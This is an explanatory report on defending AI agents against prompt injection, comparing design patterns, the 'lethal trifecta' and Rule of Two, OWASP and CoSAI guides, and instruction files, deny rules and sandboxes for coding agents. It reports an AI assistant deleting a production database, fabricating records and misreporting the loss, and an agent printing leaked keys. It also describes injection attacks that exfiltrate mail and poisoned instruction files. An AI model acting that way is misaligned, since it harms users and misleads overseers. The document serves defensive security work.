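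In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. Hostile text in those results therefore can't affect it. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might link to the customer's last order or to the password settings, but do nothing else. This makes the agent much less flexible, because it can handle only requests that its developers anticipated. An email assistant built this way could open the latest message but couldn't summarise it.

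Plan-then-execute gives the model more freedom. The model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the system then runs them in order. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third step, but it can change the email's text. The agent also can't change the plan if it finds something unexpected. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are too general. An agent that is only allowed to find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

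The map-reduce pattern suits tasks with many documents. For example, to find this month's invoices, the system gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. It then collects the files marked "yes", and another model emails them to the accounts department. A hostile file can trick its model into answering "yes", but it can't affect the other files. Tasks that divide this neatly are hard to find. An agent that summarises product reviews under fixed headings such as "good price" will miss any complaint that doesn't fit one of them.

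The dual-LLM pattern is more flexible, but it can still be very restrictive when the untrusted text is technical. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model should turn outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This keeps hidden instructions from reaching the privileged model, but it also removes the explanations and code examples that make documentation useful. That is a serious loss because so many agent projects are for coding.

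With code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses, the model writes a whole program that calls tools and quarantined models, and the system runs it on the untrusted data. In a database agent, this stops text in the database from influencing the model that writes the code. But that model can't check whether the results answer the question, so the user has to notice when they don't.

Context minimisation protects against hostile users, or users who have pasted in hostile text. A car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database search, then delete the message before a model writes the reply. Deleting the message removes any instruction to offer a huge discount, but it also means the reply can't use any details that the search left out. This pattern does little for an email assistant, since its user already has access to the mailbox and gains nothing by attacking it.

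For the email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend plan-then-execute, code-then-execute or dual LLM. They expect little loss of usefulness in most cases because untrusted mail should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. That holds for "tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday next week", if the plan can handle an unknown number of recipients, but not for context-dependent requests such as "do what Amy asks in her email". The work by Wang and colleagues suggests that such requests deserve more weight than the design-patterns paper gives them.

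None of the three patterns protects the content of a message. If the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up confidential information and include it in the reply in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns. They also recommend building agents for one specific application, because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

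### Why practitioners want limits outside the model

Each of these patterns relies on an enforced control, such as the controller in the dual-LLM design, to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. Many practitioners prefer this approach to training the agent's model to resist attacks or having a separate filter inspect its inputs, because those alternatives depend on a model behaving well. The filter is often a model too, and an attacker can target it in the same way.

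Defences of this type often do well in tests that use a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules), using attacks adjusted to each defence. Willison reports that these attacks got past most of the defences most of the time, although the developers of most of them had originally reported almost no successful attacks. The paper doesn't give a failure rate for later defences, but it is a good reason to distrust any new one whose makers have tried only fixed attacks.

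The vendors' own fixes support this, since they usually repaired the products on Willison's list by blocking the route by which data left. The security blog mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed Meta's post the next day, commenting "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" The blogger added that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed.

Filters can still be useful as an extra layer, since an attacker then has to get past both the filter and the agent's model. Meta recommends several layers and includes its own Prompt Guard, which looks for possible injections, among the tools that complement its rule. It also hopes that "oversight agents" will one day carry out the approval checks that humans do now. This would make the rule much easier to follow, but the protection would again depend on a model's judgement. A builder should want strong evidence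 from adaptive tests before accepting an oversight agent as a "reliable means of validation".

An enforced control also has to be beyond the model's influence. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The sandbox was separate software, but the agent's output could change its boundary.

### From blog posts to OWASP's report

In June 2025, the trifecta was advice from one developer, Willison, on his own blog. He also sent it to his newsletter subscribers with his review of the design-patterns paper, so they received the warning and some possible remedies together. He kept applying the name to new products, and by 2026 he had tagged 30 posts "lethal-trifecta". Meta then backed the idea in its post, giving it the support of a large company.

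In 2026, OWASP included both rules in its guide *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. OWASP wrote the guide for developers, security professionals and decision-makers, many of whom wouldn't follow a developer's blog. A reviewer who wants a colleague to remove a tool can now cite a known organisation's guide.

The wording has changed as people have repeated the rules. Help Net Security's article on the OWASP report describes the Rule of Two as allowing an unsupervised agent at most two of Willison's three properties. This leaves out "sensitive systems" and "change state", the additions that make Meta's rule wider. A reader who relied on the article could let an assistant delete mail without approval and believe that it complied with the rule. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes the third property as "changing state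 externally". A reader could easily miss that an image request can carry data out without changing anything. A policy that includes one of the rules should therefore copy it from the original post.

The repetition also makes the rules look better tested than they are. Meta based its rule partly on Willison's, and later writers drew on both. Incidents support the trifecta well, because attackers and researchers have repeatedly stolen data from agents with all three abilities. The Rule of Two has less evidence behind it, since Meta's post relies on reasoning and hypothetical agents and doesn't compare teams that followed the rule with teams that didn't. The rule is still sensible, because an attack that needs three things will fail if one is missing, but nobody has shown how often teams apply it correctly.

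### What the rules leave out

Both rules address attacks, but an agent can do serious damage without being attacked. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database also created thousands of fictional records and wrongly told its user that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Meta's hypothetical coding agent satisfies the Rule of Two because it reads only trusted text, even though it has access to production systems and can change them. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. For a coding agent, least privilege might mean permission to read the production database but not to delete from it.

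Checking each agent separately can leave another gap when agents are combined. For example, one agent might read web pages and save notes in a shared folder. It passes because it has no private data. A second agent reads the notes, searches the company's files and sends email. It also passes if its builder treats the notes as trustworthy. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can then reach the second agent through the notes, and the two agents together have all three properties.

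Willison warned in 2023 about this kind of chain, in which one model's output becomes another's input. He advised treating the output of any model that has read untrusted text as untrusted too. The same applies to a single agent that saves notes between sessions. Meta's rule counts properties within a session, but an untrusted instruction saved in the notes will return if the agent reads them in a new session. A builder therefore has to trace where text came from as well as count what each agent can do.

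The Rule of Two also depends heavily on human approval whenever an agent needs all three properties. Willison expected approval to fail in practice, because people who see constant requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think checking a draft is fairly easy on a desktop computer but could be much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss stolen data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't show. Software can remove those characters before the user sees the draft, and again before the message goes out.

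## Choosing among the published guides

Longer guides cover the mistakes and excessive privileges that the Rule of Two leaves out, but there are more of them than a busy team can read. OWASP's GenAI Security Project released five between 27 October and 24 November 2026, including *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project's work on agents, said in June that "there is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

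Teams can skip most of the published guides if they choose based on their task. A manager deciding whether to allow an agent needs different advice from a developer connecting one to an MCP server.

### Deciding whether to deploy an agent

A manager could start with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as 30 pages long and as the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those countries. The main advice, according to another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), is to build in security controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. A company might first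 let the email assistant summarise mail, then write drafts, and let it send them only after months without trouble.

The guide covers both attacks and risks that arise from an agent's own behaviour, according to *Joint Guidance*, the page about it from New Zealand's NCSC-NZ. Those risks probably include accidents like Replit's deleted database. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, pointed to the growing use of agents in mission-critical environments when it announced the guide. NSA (2026) called the guide comprehensive, but its 30 pages are meant for every kind of organisation and leave little room for the settings of a particular product.

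OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, the June 2026 report that includes the trifecta and the Rule of Two, suits organisations that already have agents running. It has a grid for checking whether an organisation's oversight has kept up. One side of the grid lists six levels of adoption, from AT0 to AT5:

- AT0, shadow AI: staff use tools that nobody approved
- AT1, vendor-embedded assistant: the vendor controls everything
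- AT2, platform-integrated: an AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code
- AT3, citizen-developer agent: a user sets up an agent without writing code, and it acts on real data
- AT4, code-executing agent: the agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges
- AT5, custom in-house agent: the organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries

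The other side grades governance from 0 to 3. At level 0, an organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own. At level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits. At level 2, it has written policies and a human approves high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At level 3, monitoring is continuous, software enforces the policies and staff can pause an agent with a kill switch.

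Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, presented the grid with coloured cells. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means security teams may not have full oversight, and red means governance is too weak. An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls made for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. Cutting permissions is usually quicker, and the design rules already recommend it.

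The adoption levels don't measure how dangerous an agent is. Anthropic's Gmail connector probably belongs at AT2, while an assistant that a company builds itself belongs at AT5, even if both can read and send the same mail. An unapproved coding agent fits AT0 and AT4 equally well. The grid is good for finding agents that nobody is watching, but a team still needs the trifecta to work out what an attacker could do with each one.

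### Checking a design for missing risks

Reviewers who want a checklist can use OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten risks and give incidents for some of them:

- Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01): hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do, as in EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw
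- Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02): the agent does damage with legitimate tools, as in a case involving Amazon's assistant Q
- Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03): leaked or inherited credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope
- Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04): someone tampers with components that the agent loads while running, with an attack through GitHub's MCP server as the example
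- Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05): ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code, as in the open-source agent AutoGPT
- Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06): false material in the agent's memory affects later behaviour, as in an attack on Google's Gemini
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07): forged messages misdirect a group of agents
- Cascading Failures (ASI08): a false signal spreads through automated systems and grows more harmful
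- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09): a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful
- Rogue Agents (ASI10): an agent conceals what it does or pursues its own course, with the Replit deletion as the example

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incidents in their post for four of the ten (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09). Some of the named incidents are also weaker evidence than the word "incident" suggests. For example, researchers found EchoLeak and reported it privately, which proves that the attack works but not that criminals use it. OWASP (2025) presents the list as "a clear starting point", and it is reasonable to use it that way.

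OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is older and broader. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and the poisoning of data or models. The next three are unbounded consumption (letting someone run up huge costs or slow the service down), misinformation, and the exposure of hidden context (material such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, which the model receives but users normally don't see). Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching) are ninth, and improper output handling is last.

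According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. An email assistant is both, so its reviewer needs both lists, but a chatbot that only answers questions from a manual needs just the LLM list.

A checklist can't show where in a particular system each risk arises. For that, a team can use MAESTRO, a method of threat modelling (working out in advance how someone could attack a system) that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

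- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem

A team using MAESTRO looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers. In the email assistant, for example, hostile text enters with the data, affects the model and reaches the mail account through the scaffolding. MAESTRO takes longer than reading a top ten list, so it best suits systems with several agents or many connections.

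MITRE ATLAS is more useful to people who test defences or investigate attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how attackers behave. ATLAS has separate entries for attackers' goals, called tactics, and for the techniques they use to reach them. A tester can record an attack as a sequence of steps, and a defender can check which of those steps they could detect from the company's logs.

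### Building the agent and connecting its tools

*Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which OWASP released on 10 November 2026, is the obvious choice for developers. It covers architecture, identity and access, protection while the agent runs, supply chains and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. A developer who has found a risk in one of the top-ten lists can use the guide to find ways to design against it. The guide is too new for anyone to have published results from using it.

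The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the non-profit standards body OASIS Open, has a more specialised paper on MCP. The paper covers nearly 40 threats in 12 categories, including access control, input validation and supply chains, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). The paper separates familiar problems that AI makes worse from those that arise only when a model chooses the tools. This helps a company divide the work, because its security staff will already know how to handle weak logins or unencrypted traffic but are less likely to have met tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.

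CoSAI followed this in April 2026 with a paper on identity and access for agents. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who work at Anthropic and IBM, use an attack on Drift, an AI chatbot platform, to illustrate the problem. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that Drift used instead of passwords to access its customers' Salesforce accounts. For ten days they copied data from more than 700 organisations, and every request looked like Drift's normal activity. The stolen tokens never expired and weren't limited in scope.

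CoSAI recommends giving each agent its own identity, reviewing its access regularly, and issuing it short-lived tokens that allow only what the task needs. For example, an email assistant that only reads mail would hold a token that can't send any, so a thief couldn't use it to send mail. CoSAI also recommends proof of possession, which makes a stolen token useless to anyone without the matching secret key. Srinivasan and Rao admit that the industry has no standard for managing agents this way. They also call CoSAI's guidance on coding assistants "principled rather than prescriptive", meaning that developers still have to work out the settings themselves.

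### One email attack under three guides

Teams that use different guides need to know when they are talking about the same thing. The hostile email that gets an assistant to forward private mail and then delete it is a good test case. The table shows one reasonable way to classify this attack.

| Part of the attack | OWASP's agentic list | OWASP's LLM list | CoSAI's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email changes what the assistant does | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Indirect prompt injection |
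| The assistant forwards and deletes mail with tools it is allowed to use | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Overly permissive entitlements |
| The attacker receives private mail | No separate entry | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Data protection |

The guides' labels are most alike for the start of an attack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines Agent Goal Hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path, which is close to what the other guides mean by prompt injection. However, CoSAI discusses indirect prompt injection in its paper on supply chains, where someone reviewing an email assistant might not think to look.

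"Tool misuse" describes what the assistant did, while "excessive agency" and "overly permissive entitlements" describe the builder's mistake in giving it so much power. The choice of label could affect the remedy, since a team that records tool misuse may start monitoring tool calls, while one that records excessive agency is more likely to remove the sending tool. A reviewer could also argue for Identity and Privilege Abuse, since the assistant acts under the user's own login. The older term "confused deputy", which CoSAI covers in its MCP paper, means a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else, and it fits the whole attack well.

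The Superhuman flaw, in which loading an image sent out stolen email, falls under yet another category, Improper Output Handling. Invicti reports that this category now includes apps that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. It is last on the LLM list, so a team that addressed only the top five risks would miss the route by which the data escaped.

OWASP's own labels can be surprising too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the GitHub MCP attack under supply chains. But the attack Willison described came through public issues and used GitHub's official server, so by TechRepublic's definitions it looks more like Agent Goal Hijack. Incident counts by category would therefore depend on who did the labelling.

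### How incident data entered the 2026 ranking

That matters because OWASP used counts of this kind for the first time in the 2026 LLM list. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs (2026), citing project co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents for this edition and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them.

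Invicti, a security company that quotes OWASP's list at length, reports that the community vote carried three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. Constantin (2026) gives the same split in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. OWASP's announcement and the list's download page mention thousands of incidents but not how much weight they carried.

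Neither account gives the formula, but it can't be a weighted average of the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Its incident rank was therefore eleventh at best, which would give it a score of at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If sensitive information disclosure came second in both rankings, as Invicti's account suggests, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP may have used shares of the vote instead of ranks, or its editors may have used their judgement to keep prompt injection at the top.

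The editors have an argument for keeping it there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes their explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible but would be hard to disprove. A low count could also mean that victims never noticed the attack, or that a vendor fixed its online service without publishing anything. Invicti goes too far when it concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working".

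Misinformation had the opposite result. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it moved from ninth place to seventh. The sources of the data may explain part of the gap. ReversingLabs mentions a database of harm caused by AI as well as vulnerability databases. A false answer that embarrasses a company could easily enter a harm database, while a prompt injection that a researcher reports privately may not enter either kind.

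Sorting the incidents could add bias. OWASP dropped 1,075 incidents, or 14%, for lack of detail, and attacks that leave little trace are more likely to be among them. An attack like the one on the email assistant also fits at least three entries on the list. If a classifier records it as a disclosure of private data, it isn't counted as prompt injection, even though prompt injection caused the leak.

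The vote also has weaknesses, since people tend to vote for risks they already know. Using both is still better than using either alone, and the disagreements between them are probably the most useful part. For a particular agent, though, it matters very little whether a risk ranks third or sixth. Excessive agency is a small problem for an email assistant that can't send or delete anything, wherever that risk is on the list.

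### Who writes the guides and who pays for them

OWASP relies on volunteers, many of whom work for companies that sell security. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the agentic list, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention "hundreds of contributors". The volunteers published an early draft, received thousands of comments and sent the text to an expert review board, whose members came from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud division and Zenity, among others.

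Sponsors pay for part of the work. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) welcomed the technology companies F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. In the same announcement, it reported that the community has passed 30,000 members, but these are the project's LinkedIn followers, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people write or review.

CoSAI has richer backers, with premier sponsors that include Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the security company Zscaler, and more than 45 partner organisations. Its four technical workstreams cover AI supply chains, preparing defenders, risk governance and secure design for agents. Everything they produce is on GitHub. People whose employers don't sponsor CoSAI can join a workstream or file an issue for free, although they may find it harder to spare the time than people who are paid to attend.

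Because vendors are involved in the lists, readers may suspect them of shaping the lists to suit their products. People at the top of OWASP's projects do work for vendors. Keren Katz, who co-led the agentic list, works for the security company Tenable, and Wilson is an executive at Exabeam. Constantin advises reading Wilson's column about the 2026 list with both his OWASP and Exabeam roles in mind. Zenity's Michael Bargury praised the agentic list in OWASP's press release, but he had sat on the review board, so his praise isn't an independent assessment.

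Vendors also use the lists in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the company's Prisma AIRS product to at least five of the ten risks and calls it "the most comprehensive platform". The company says it collaborated with OWASP on the list. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products, which can help buyers find products but is not evidence that they work.

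The projects' defence is that anyone can take part and that competitors watch one another. One company would struggle to insert a risk that only its product solves if Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon were reviewing the same draft. But companies could still share a bias towards problems they can all sell tools for. The low vote for misinformation might be an example, since security products do less about wrong answers than about attacks, but voters may have thought it less dangerous. A breakdown of the vote by employer would help settle this, but OWASP's announcement doesn't include one.

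Vendors probably have more influence over which risks get attention than over the basic remedies. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions, which a team can do without buying anything. Willison, who has no security product to sell, gives similar advice. A recommendation to add a new layer of monitoring warrants more caution than one to remove a tool.

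### A comparison of 16 frameworks

Someone with time for only one guide may want the one that covers the most. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They belong to a small organisation called Crew Scaler and wrote the study in response to NIST's request for information.

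The researchers began with an 86-chapter technical description of how such systems work. They used a generative model to produce about 1,700 threats from it, each with an explanation of why it was different from the risks of a single model. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the threats for accuracy and relevance. The researchers then organised them into 193 main items in nine categories and scored each framework on every item, using a three-point scale.

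OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and led for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led for development and operation. The 16 frameworks were weakest on non-determinism (an agent may behave differently when given the same input twice), with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. There were five threats that no framework covered.

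OWASP's 65.3% can't be the share of threats it covers, because the study also found that no framework covered a majority of any single category. The scale probably runs from 1 to 3, since the researchers expected an average of at least 2. If the percentage is the average score divided by 3, OWASP averaged about 1.96, just below what they expected, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

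The scoring needs an independent check. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored the frameworks themselves and describe no second team that repeated the work. They mention validation by "domain experts" in the abstract, but in the method they describe only one reviewer in a first round, who checked the threats and not the scores.

The list of threats favours some frameworks over others. The technical description has a section on NVIDIA's NeMo software, and several threats involve particular NVIDIA products, which many teams don't use. The researchers also told the model to avoid risks that NIST's publications already covered, so a NIST framework would lose credit for what it does best. Long guides also have an advantage because they have room to mention more threats, even though mentioning a threat doesn't prevent it.

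The study offers decent evidence that no single guide is enough for a system with many agents, but only weak evidence that OWASP's guidance is the best choice for any particular job. It did not test whether teams that follow any of the frameworks suffer fewer attacks.

### Whether OWASP's crosswalk reduces the duplication

Teams that need several guides will find the same risk under several names. OWASP addresses this with a crosswalk, a document that matches entries in one guide to entries in others. It announced its GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk in September 2026, along with the Agent Control Standard, a donated project for enforcing limits on running agents. The 2026 LLM list also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, two NIST publications and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

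The mapping saves work for a company that has to report to several audiences. If the company removes the email assistant's sending tool and records this under Excessive Agency, it can look up the matching entry in the framework a customer uses without assessing the assistant again. The appendix also specifies the version of each framework, so a later revision won't change what an old report meant, but somebody will have to redo the mapping when the frameworks change.

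The match will often be loose, as the email attack showed. A link between Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse shows that the two are related, but not that one describes the cause and the other the result. Three of the nine frameworks are OWASP's own: the agentic list, the data security guide and the scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The nine don't include CoSAI's MCP paper or MAESTRO.

A crosswalk also doesn't stop anyone from writing another guide. OWASP has published cheat sheets on MCP and agent identity, which CoSAI's two papers also cover, and CoSAI (2026) is planning a second version of its MCP guidance. Cooperation between the publishers might do more. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have joined CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee, where they could agree to divide up the subjects. So far, CoSAI has promised only to align their efforts and share best practices.

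## Putting the advice into instruction files, permissions and sandboxes

Even with a detailed guide, developers still have to work out the settings for their own agent. In a coding agent, a team can write the same limit as a sentence in an instruction file, as a sandbox setting, or as a permission rule, which tells the agent's software to allow an action, block it or ask the user first. Permission rules and sandboxes are enforced, but most of what teams write and copy seems to be sentences in instruction files.

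### How configuration spreads

Instruction files are the most widely used of eight ways to configure coding agents on GitHub, according to earlier research that *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reviews. They have no mechanism for sharing across repositories, as *@skills* (2026) points out, so people who like another team's file copy it.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) measured copying across 10,008 public repositories that contained agent configuration. The rate of exact duplicates was 18.75%, or 10.1% after allowing for forks, which are copies of a whole repository. About three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organisations, although this figure still includes forks. These rates probably understate borrowing, because a copied file with one changed line is no longer an exact duplicate.

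The same study found permission declarations in under 1% of its sample. It calls the figure indicative because it had only 31 confirmed examples and configuration formats have no standard way to write permissions. A project's own repository also may not show every limit its developers use, since some developers keep their agent settings in a separate repository of personal configuration (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026). Even so, a team that copies a public configuration will usually get advice for the model but no enforced limits.

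Skills spread more easily. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. A user can install a skill from a public GitHub repository with one command through the registry skills.sh, which ranks skills by number of installs rather than by safety. Another marketplace, SkillsMP, had over 2 million listings when *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) examined it. People mostly reuse those skills by copying and editing the main file, and the registries don't track the copies. If an author removes a dangerous instruction from the original, nobody can notify the owners of the copies.

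Security rules may be an exception to this copying. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, extracted 870 security-related sentences and lines from public CLAUDE.md files, excluding forks. Only 17 were extra copies of another, even after Yan ignored differences in formatting, names and numbers. Developers seem to write most of these rules in their own words, so they rarely benefit from wording that someone else has tested.

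Copied files can also carry an attack. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file that tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server before it renames a function. The agent could do both and still pass every test. The paper's tool, also called Aletheia, lists the permissions that a file's instructions require, then runs the task again with one permission removed. If the result still passes the tests, the task didn't need that permission and the file is suspicious.

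Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in an existing collection and 3 of 85 harmless ones, for an average of 22 US cents per file. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the tool. Aletheia also needs a good set of tests for the task. A team without such tests can still read a borrowed instruction file line by line, as it would read borrowed code.

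### "Do not read the secrets file" in three forms

Suppose a project keeps its database password in a file called .env, and the team doesn't want its coding agent to read that file. The easiest approach is to write "Do not read the secrets file" in CLAUDE.md.

The advantage of a sentence is its breadth, since a model that understands it may also avoid a backup copy of the file or a script that prints the password. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But nothing stops the model from reading the file if it misunderstands the sentence or follows a hostile instruction from a web page instead. The developer gets no warning either, because the instruction file looks the same whether or not anything enforces it.

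The team could add a deny rule for the file's path. The agent's software then checks each attempt to open that path and blocks it, whatever the model outputs. But the agent may still be able to reach the password another way. A rule that blocks a command for displaying the file may not block a short script that opens it, because the software can check only the command's text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source agent Hermes removes disguises such as extra quotation marks before comparing a command with its list of dangerous ones, evidently because its developers expect simple matching to fail.

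Deny rules also can't inspect content. Claude Code can block a command or a path, but none of its built-in controls can check whether a file the agent is about to commit contains a password. A team that wants to enforce "never commit secrets" has to add something else, such as a secret scanner that runs before each commit.

A sandbox prevents the agent from using a script to read the file, because the operating system refuses to open the file for any program inside the sandbox. In August 2026, Claude Code's documentation described a setting called sandbox.credentials, which hides named credential files and environment variables (values that the operating system passes to programs) from sandboxed shell commands. The setting covers only those commands, so the team still needs its deny rule for the agent's own file-reading tool.

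Some sandboxes don't stop commands from reading files. On Linux, the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex CLI makes the disk read-only except for certain folders, according to Barbaste and colleagues. A command could still read a password stored on the disk unless the team adds a further limit. The sandbox can also block network access, so the command couldn't send the password anywhere. But the password would still be in the model's context, and the agent might pass it to a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

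All three forms protect a particular file, but secrets tend to exist in more than one place. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, reports an accidental example. The software that ran his experiment left four AI vendors' keys in every agent's environment variables. In one run, an agent listed its environment and printed all four keys, which a deny rule for .env would not have prevented.

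A sandbox that withholds the database password can also break legitimate work, since tests that connect to the database will fail. The team could give the agent a separate password for a test database with no real data in it. This is another use of least privilege, and it limits the damage if the other protections fail.

### How many written rules have a matching control

The secrets rule is unusually easy to enforce because it names one file. Most security rules in real instruction files are less specific. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (*Agent READMEs*, 2025) and Yan studied what developers write in these files.

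Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 repositories. To exclude toy projects, they used only repositories with at least five GitHub stars. Two researchers read a random sample of 332 files and labelled the subjects each file covered. Testing appeared in 75.9% of them and security in only 14.8%.

That 14.8% is not the share of files that limit what the agent may do, because the security label also covers the safety of the software under development. One file, for example, explains how the project keeps different users' workspaces apart. A rule that does limit the agent, such as "push only when asked", could easily go under the development process, which had its own label.

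Yan found a higher figure by counting individual passages. The study collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files through a GitHub search in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of these passages as security-related, and they appeared in 201 of the files, or 42%. A file counted if it had a single such sentence, including one about destructive commands or required approvals. Developers therefore seem to write more limits for agents than the 14.8% suggests, but usually not in a section about security.

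Yan's main question was whether Claude Code already had a built-in control for each rule. The language model classified 16.6% of the 870 as having one. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Yan estimates that 4.4% had a match under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule. The estimate was 14.3% under a looser standard, which accepted a control that could target the right command or path.

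The strict figure is low, at 4.4%, because it counts only sentences that translate exactly into a rule the software can enforce. "Do not run rails credentials" counts because a deny rule can block that exact command. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" does not, because the software can't detect whether a release is under way. A cautious team could still enforce more than 4.4% by accepting blunter limits, such as making the agent ask before every publication, even if some of the questions are unnecessary.

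A missing match also doesn't mean a rule is unenforced, because a team may enforce it with its own scripts or automated checks. The sample contains many small, new projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. The search by rule words found only about two thirds of the security rules in a set of files that a practitioner read in full. These limits don't weaken Yan's practical point that a developer can't tell from the file which rules have a control behind them. Yan found that neither "never" nor "must" indicated which rules had one.

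Even the documentation is easy to misread. Yan rechecked the study's own table of Claude Code's controls and found that it listed additionalDirectories as restricting access, when the setting gives the agent access to more folders. Yan also found that a list of allowed websites blocks nothing unless the developer turns on a stricter mode. Neither mistake changed the study's results, but a team that made either one would be less protected than it thought. The safest check is to ask the agent to do the forbidden thing, using a dummy password or a harmless website, and see whether the software stops it.

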